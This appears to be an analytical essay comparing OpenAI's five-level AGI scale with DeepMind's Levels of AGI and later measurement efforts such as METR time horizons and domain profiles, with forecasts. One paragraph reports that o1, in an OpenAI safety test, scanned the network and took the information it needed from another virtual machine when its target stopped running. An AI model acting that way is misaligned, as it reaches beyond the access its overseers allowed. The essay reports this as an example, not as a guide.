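Altman's October 2024 claim that o1 had reached Level 2 on OpenAI's scale was fair by Bloomberg's wording, which compares a Reasoner to a person with a doctorate. To reach Level 2 on DeepMind's scale, o1 would have had to match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

On DeepMind's scale, o1 was probably still at Level 1, Emerging AGI, though its mathematics was much better than that level. People could still beat it on a test of everyday reasoning puzzles. It could pick up a method from examples within a conversation, but unlike an employee, it did not keep learning from one conversation to the next. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noted that, according to Morris and colleagues, AI systems of around 2024 reached only Emerging AGI.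 They didn't rate o1 itself, and without an agreed test any rating of it is an estimate.

Making o1 far better at mathematics would have strengthened its claim to be a Reasoner but barely changed its level on DeepMind's scale, which depends on how many other tasks a system does well. Conversely, a system that matched the median translator, bookkeeper and teacher, and was equally good at most other mental work, would be Competent AGI. But if hard science were among its few weaknesses, it might still fail to match someone with a doctorate and so fall short of being a Reasoner.

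### Which tasks, and which people?

In 2023 nobody could calculate DeepMind's percentiles for a general system, even though they look more exact than OpenAI's phrases. "Levels of AGI" deliberately proposed no benchmark. It left open which tasks should count, whether some should be compulsory, and what share a system has to pass. Its definition says "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would fit the word "most" but fall short of the share they expected.

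The human comparison group is just as uncertain. "The median skilled chess player" could mean the median among everyone who knows the rules or among tournament players, and a program could easily beat the first and lose to the second. A system's rating also depends on who operates it. The paper rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work.

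According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that DeepMind's grid treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it instead. This seems right, since a system that can do half of all office work is neither narrow nor fully general.

DeepMind has nonetheless found the levels useful for planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) designed their safety measures for "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)", a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left new risks from superintelligence for later work. The level was previously called Virtuoso, and Morris and colleagues adopted the new name in their own paper that September. A rough boundary is enough for deciding which dangers to prepare for, but certifying that a particular model has crossed it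 would take much better measurements.

DeepMind's researchers began to work on those measurements in 2026. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, treat a system's AGI level as the floor of its abilities, with spikes of higher performance above it. They measure each ability by how many standard deviations a model's score lies above or below the human average:

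*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's *z*-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a *z*-score of −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model was in the top 3% at mathematics and the bottom 16% at visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had *z*-scores of 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 in visual reasoning.

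If these two tests measured all of intelligence, Gemini would have risen from Emerging to Competent in one generation, entirely because of visual reasoning. However, the comparison is flawed because neither human group represents skilled adults. The AIME is a contest for strong secondary-school students, who are skilled but mostly not adults, and the ARC-AGI-1 average is for people in general. The paper uses the figures only to illustrate the method.

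The same paper also suggests that a system with a Competent floor and the right spikes could replace workers in some sectors before anyone builds Expert AGI. That would be a large economic change at a level well below where the 2023 paper placed OpenAI's definition of AGI.

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues proposed a fuller test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. Testers would give AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting ten-entry profile would show weaknesses that a single level would hide.

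The proposal would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 paper compares them with adults skilled at the task. This is a much lower standard for specialised work. Most adults know little law, so an AI could beat the median adult on legal questions and still be worse than almost every lawyer. A system above the median on all ten faculties would therefore not necessarily be Competent AGI in the 2023 sense.

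Many of the tests also had yet to be built. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing ones, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four abilities and of executive functions such as planning. Outside DeepMind, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) had already scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, using its own set of ten cognitive domains. Burnell and colleagues cite it among earlier efforts that, in their view, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI robustly with people.

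Even a complete set of such tests would not show whether OpenAI had built an Innovator. Burnell and colleagues left creativity off their list of faculties because it is hard to isolate and people disagree about what counts as high quality. They would test related abilities instead, such as producing many different ideas. They also recommend trying a system on the work it will do before deploying it, since a good cognitive profile doesn't guarantee good results.

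## Are the levels a real sequence, and can they help forecast AGI?

The five levels are a rough guess at the order in which AI capabilities will develop, and AI has followed that order only in part. Reasoning models came before useful agents, and there is a good explanation for that. But a system doesn't have to pass one level before reaching the next. The scale is even less useful for forecasting, because it includes no dates and no measure of how far apart the levels are.

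### Stages or separate abilities?

OpenAI's levels look more like different uses of AI than stages of a single process, although the numbering implies that each level lies beyond the last. Solving hard problems, carrying out long tasks, inventing things and running an organisation are separate abilities, and people often have some without the others. A family bakery can stay in business for decades without employing anyone who has a doctorate or has ever invented anything. It does the work of an organisation, which is Level 5, without meeting the standards for Levels 2 and 4.

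Some AI systems don't fit the order either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps scientists who design drugs, so it arguably meets the weak reading of Level 4. But it doesn't meet Level 1, because it can't hold a conversation.

The label "human-level" also fits the upper levels poorly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence: a mind like ours but much faster, a mind of much higher quality, and a large group of lesser minds that together outperform any existing one. An Innovator that found what no person could find would be the second form, and an Organization of thousands of agents could be the third.

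Whether this objection succeeds depends on what kind of organisation OpenAI had in mind. An AI that replaced a ten-person accountancy firm would do more than any one accountant, but the firm already does that without being considered superintelligent. OpenAI's wording covers both that AI and one that could outperform a multinational, and the two would require very different preparations.

### Uneven progress

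Events in 2026 challenged the order of the levels. On the strong readings, OpenAI's systems reached Level 4 in mathematics before they had clearly reached Level 3 in general. In October its models produced mathematics that meets even the strong reading of Level 4, but the company's September study had found that people stepped in during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

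METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar pattern in November. Models were still improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

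A likely cause is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check each attempt immediately, such as a proof or a piece of code. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Progress therefore depends heavily on how easy the work is to check, which the level numbers don't reflect. Proving a new theorem is Level 4 work, yet it is easier to check than organising a conference, which is Level 3 work that nobody can score automatically.

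In OpenAI's defence, Altman introduced the levels as "our best guess roughly of the order of things", not as a strict sequence, in Y Combinator's podcast interview *How To Build The Future* (November 2024). The guess was right about the next step, since OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, four months before Operator, an agent.

There is also a reason to expect reasoners before agents. An agent has to get many steps right in a row. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Real agents can often recover from errors, but reasoning helps with that too, because a model that thinks before and after it acts is more likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

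o1 itself showed how close the two levels are. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, it had to exploit a weakness in software running on a particular part of a cloud system. The target stopped running, so o1 scanned the network and found the information on another virtual machine, as Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* recounts. OpenAI's first Reasoner was already taking actions, months before the company claimed to have started on Level 3.

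The order holds up better within a single field. In mathematics, models could solve hard problems in 2024, and by 2026 teams of agents could work for a day or more and were producing important new results. So the levels may describe a common order in which AI advances within a field, starting early in mathematics and late in, say, event planning. If so, describing a company as "at Level 3" is incomplete without naming the kind of work.

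### Is AGI a threshold at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI, the scale's endpoint, is a definite milestone. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project reached a clear milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb immediately changed world politics. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor an immediate effect of that kind.

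They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- Some definitions, like the one in OpenAI's charter, concern effects on the world. No laboratory test can settle these, because the effects depend on what people allow. For example, an AI can't outperform a medical researcher at the whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on patients.
- Others concern how a system works inside, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe.
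- The most common kind relies on test scores, and this encourages developers to build systems that beat the tests without being useful.

OpenAI's scale has two of these problems. Level 5 depends on what people let an AI do, and Level 2 makes it tempting for companies to treat exam results as proof of reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act, since new technologies take decades to spread through an economy. Such a declaration would have had consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft under their contract. But they rewrote the contract in April 2026, and the blogger natlikethat observes in *Why there is no AGI* that a calendar date replaced the AGI threshold. This change fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

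The essay allows for one exception, which is that some changes could be sudden if AI began to speed up AI research, and it recommends early-warning systems for this. The exception looks more important now than it did in 2025. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that a heavily redacted METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This supports the view that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, but it also suggests that another threshold may be worth watching.

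Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term harms science because a vague goal leads to claims that nobody can refute. It also permits what they call "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers decide what a term means in practice while outsiders assume it means something else. Levels 3 and 4 leave room for this because each has a weak and a strong reading. For example, a company can announce an agent because its system booked a restaurant, while the public may imagine a system that can do an employee's job.

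They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. They consider the objection that better definitions would solve the problem, and agree that Google DeepMind's levels partly do this. But they reply that people like AGI as a goal because it is a single one, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. This is a stronger case against the word "AGI" than against every scale with stages. Whether a system can work for three days without help is a specific question that is worth asking even if nobody mentions AGI. However, a single numbered ladder does suggest that all of AI has one direction, which is the assumption they reject.

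### A profile instead of a level

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in February 2026 that AGI might not be the next big breakthrough because AI's intelligence is "jagged", meaning it can be powerful in some ways and weak in others, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). Dan Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues try to measure this jaggedness in *A Definition of AGI*.

"A Definition of AGI" describes AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The resulting test covers ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

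| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The table shows differences that a single level would hide. The total rose by 30 points between the two models, including 13 in mathematics and reasoning, but three domains didn't improve. The zero for storing memories matters for agents because a system that retains nothing has to learn the job again each time. Developers get round this by feeding the model long records of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Agent teams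 have since completed mathematical projects lasting from a day and a half to 24 days, so such workarounds may work for longer tasks than Hendrycks and colleagues expected, at least with people organising the work.

The total score is less useful than the profile of scores across domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally, which would give a system nine points towards AGI for scoring 90% on speed even if it could remember nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that although the domains come from an established theory, the assessor still chooses how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the results.

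The profile also can't measure ability above its maximum scores. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics because the standard is an educated adult, not a research mathematician, so the theorems of October 2026 would not have earned OpenAI's model another point. A profile of this kind can show what an AI lacks but can't identify an Innovator. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with other kinds of AI separately and note that some could arrive before or after AGI. One is "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without human input.

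### Order without distances

Altman has made two predictions about how quickly Level 3 would follow Level 2. At a T-Mobile event in September 2024, he said that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 "took a while" but that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", Axios reported. In the Y Combinator interview two months later, he said that OpenAI would reach agents "faster than people expect".

Altman's first prediction was right on the weak reading of Level 3, since only four months passed between the launches of o1 and Operator, compared with about 22 between ChatGPT and o1. On the strong reading it was probably wrong, because two years after o1, OpenAI was still describing its research intern as a system that works under human direction. His second prediction could hardly have failed, since he didn't say which people he meant or what they expected.

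He was more specific about Level 4. He told Y Combinator that he used to expect the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 to be much harder and to need some fairly large new ideas. Then a start-up called Camfer entered a hackathon for o1 with a program that repeatedly redesigned a wing section, turning a shape that couldn't fly into one with competitive lift. This and a few other demonstrations convinced him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" from existing models. If a few demonstrations could change his estimate so much, he can't have learned much from the numbering about how hard the jump would be.

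Numbered levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the size of the gaps between them. A forecast based on the average time per level therefore depends on how many levels OpenAI defined. The first two steps took 22 months and four months, an average of 13, which would put Level 4 in February 2026. If OpenAI had divided Level 2 into two levels, the average would have been under nine months and the forecast would have moved to autumn 2025, with no change in the technology.

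Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds the same problem in most measurements of AI. A one-point gain on a benchmark can be trivial or enormous, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that higher scores usually mean better models, so the order is roughly reliable. But without equal steps, nobody can use the scores to tell whether progress is speeding up.

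### Dates and task lengths

OpenAI's research goals of October 2025 were better forecasts than anything Altman had said about the levels. The company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first deadline forced OpenAI to report a result, though the company graded itself. The 2028 goal would be a fairer test if OpenAI published the tasks and the required success rate in advance. "Recursive AI" would be one demanding standard for that goal, but an automated researcher could be very useful and still need people to set its direction.

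METR's time horizon goes further by measuring progress in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR tests agents on software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. OpenAI's draft paper was moving towards a similar unit with its tasks that take an expert an hour.

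If the horizon doubles every *d* days, a horizon of *H*₀ grows after *t* days to

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period it covered, and about 131 days since 2023. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

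Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to make a forecast in January 2026. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative, a correction no one could have made in this way to a forecast of "Level 4 fairly soon".

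The same figures give a rough forecast for the strong reading of Level 3. If "several days" means three eight-hour working days, the target is a horizon of 24 hours. A 12-hour horizon is one doubling short of that, or about 131 days at the faster rate. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. From the bottom of that range, the wait would be about 285 days, while at the top the model had already passed 24 hours. The forecast also covers only software tasks at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers.

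The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, but it does change when a milestone is reached. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 would move the date of any milestone by about five months.

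Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the curve assume that past growth will continue on longer tasks, which may be harder in new ways.

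METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

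### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

In August 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year, according to the Japanese technology site Ledge.ai (2026). The remark comes from interviews with OpenAI's leaders for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Unlike his predictions about the levels, this forecast has a date, but it has no test for whether the system is AGI. Outsiders might never see an internal system, and OpenAI would decide whether to call it AGI.

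Forecasting sites need questions with clear answers, but those answers may not be interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could answer all of them correctly and still be a poor colleague. A question about whether OpenAI had reached Level 3 would also need a specific test, and a forecaster's probability would depend mostly on whether that test required one action or several days of work.

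The researcher Ege Erdil has been more sceptical than Altman about the pace, arguing that transformative AI capabilities are several decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor listed his argument as further reading in May 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026. He and Altman could both be right, because a system that Altman calls AGI might not be capable enough to transform the economy.
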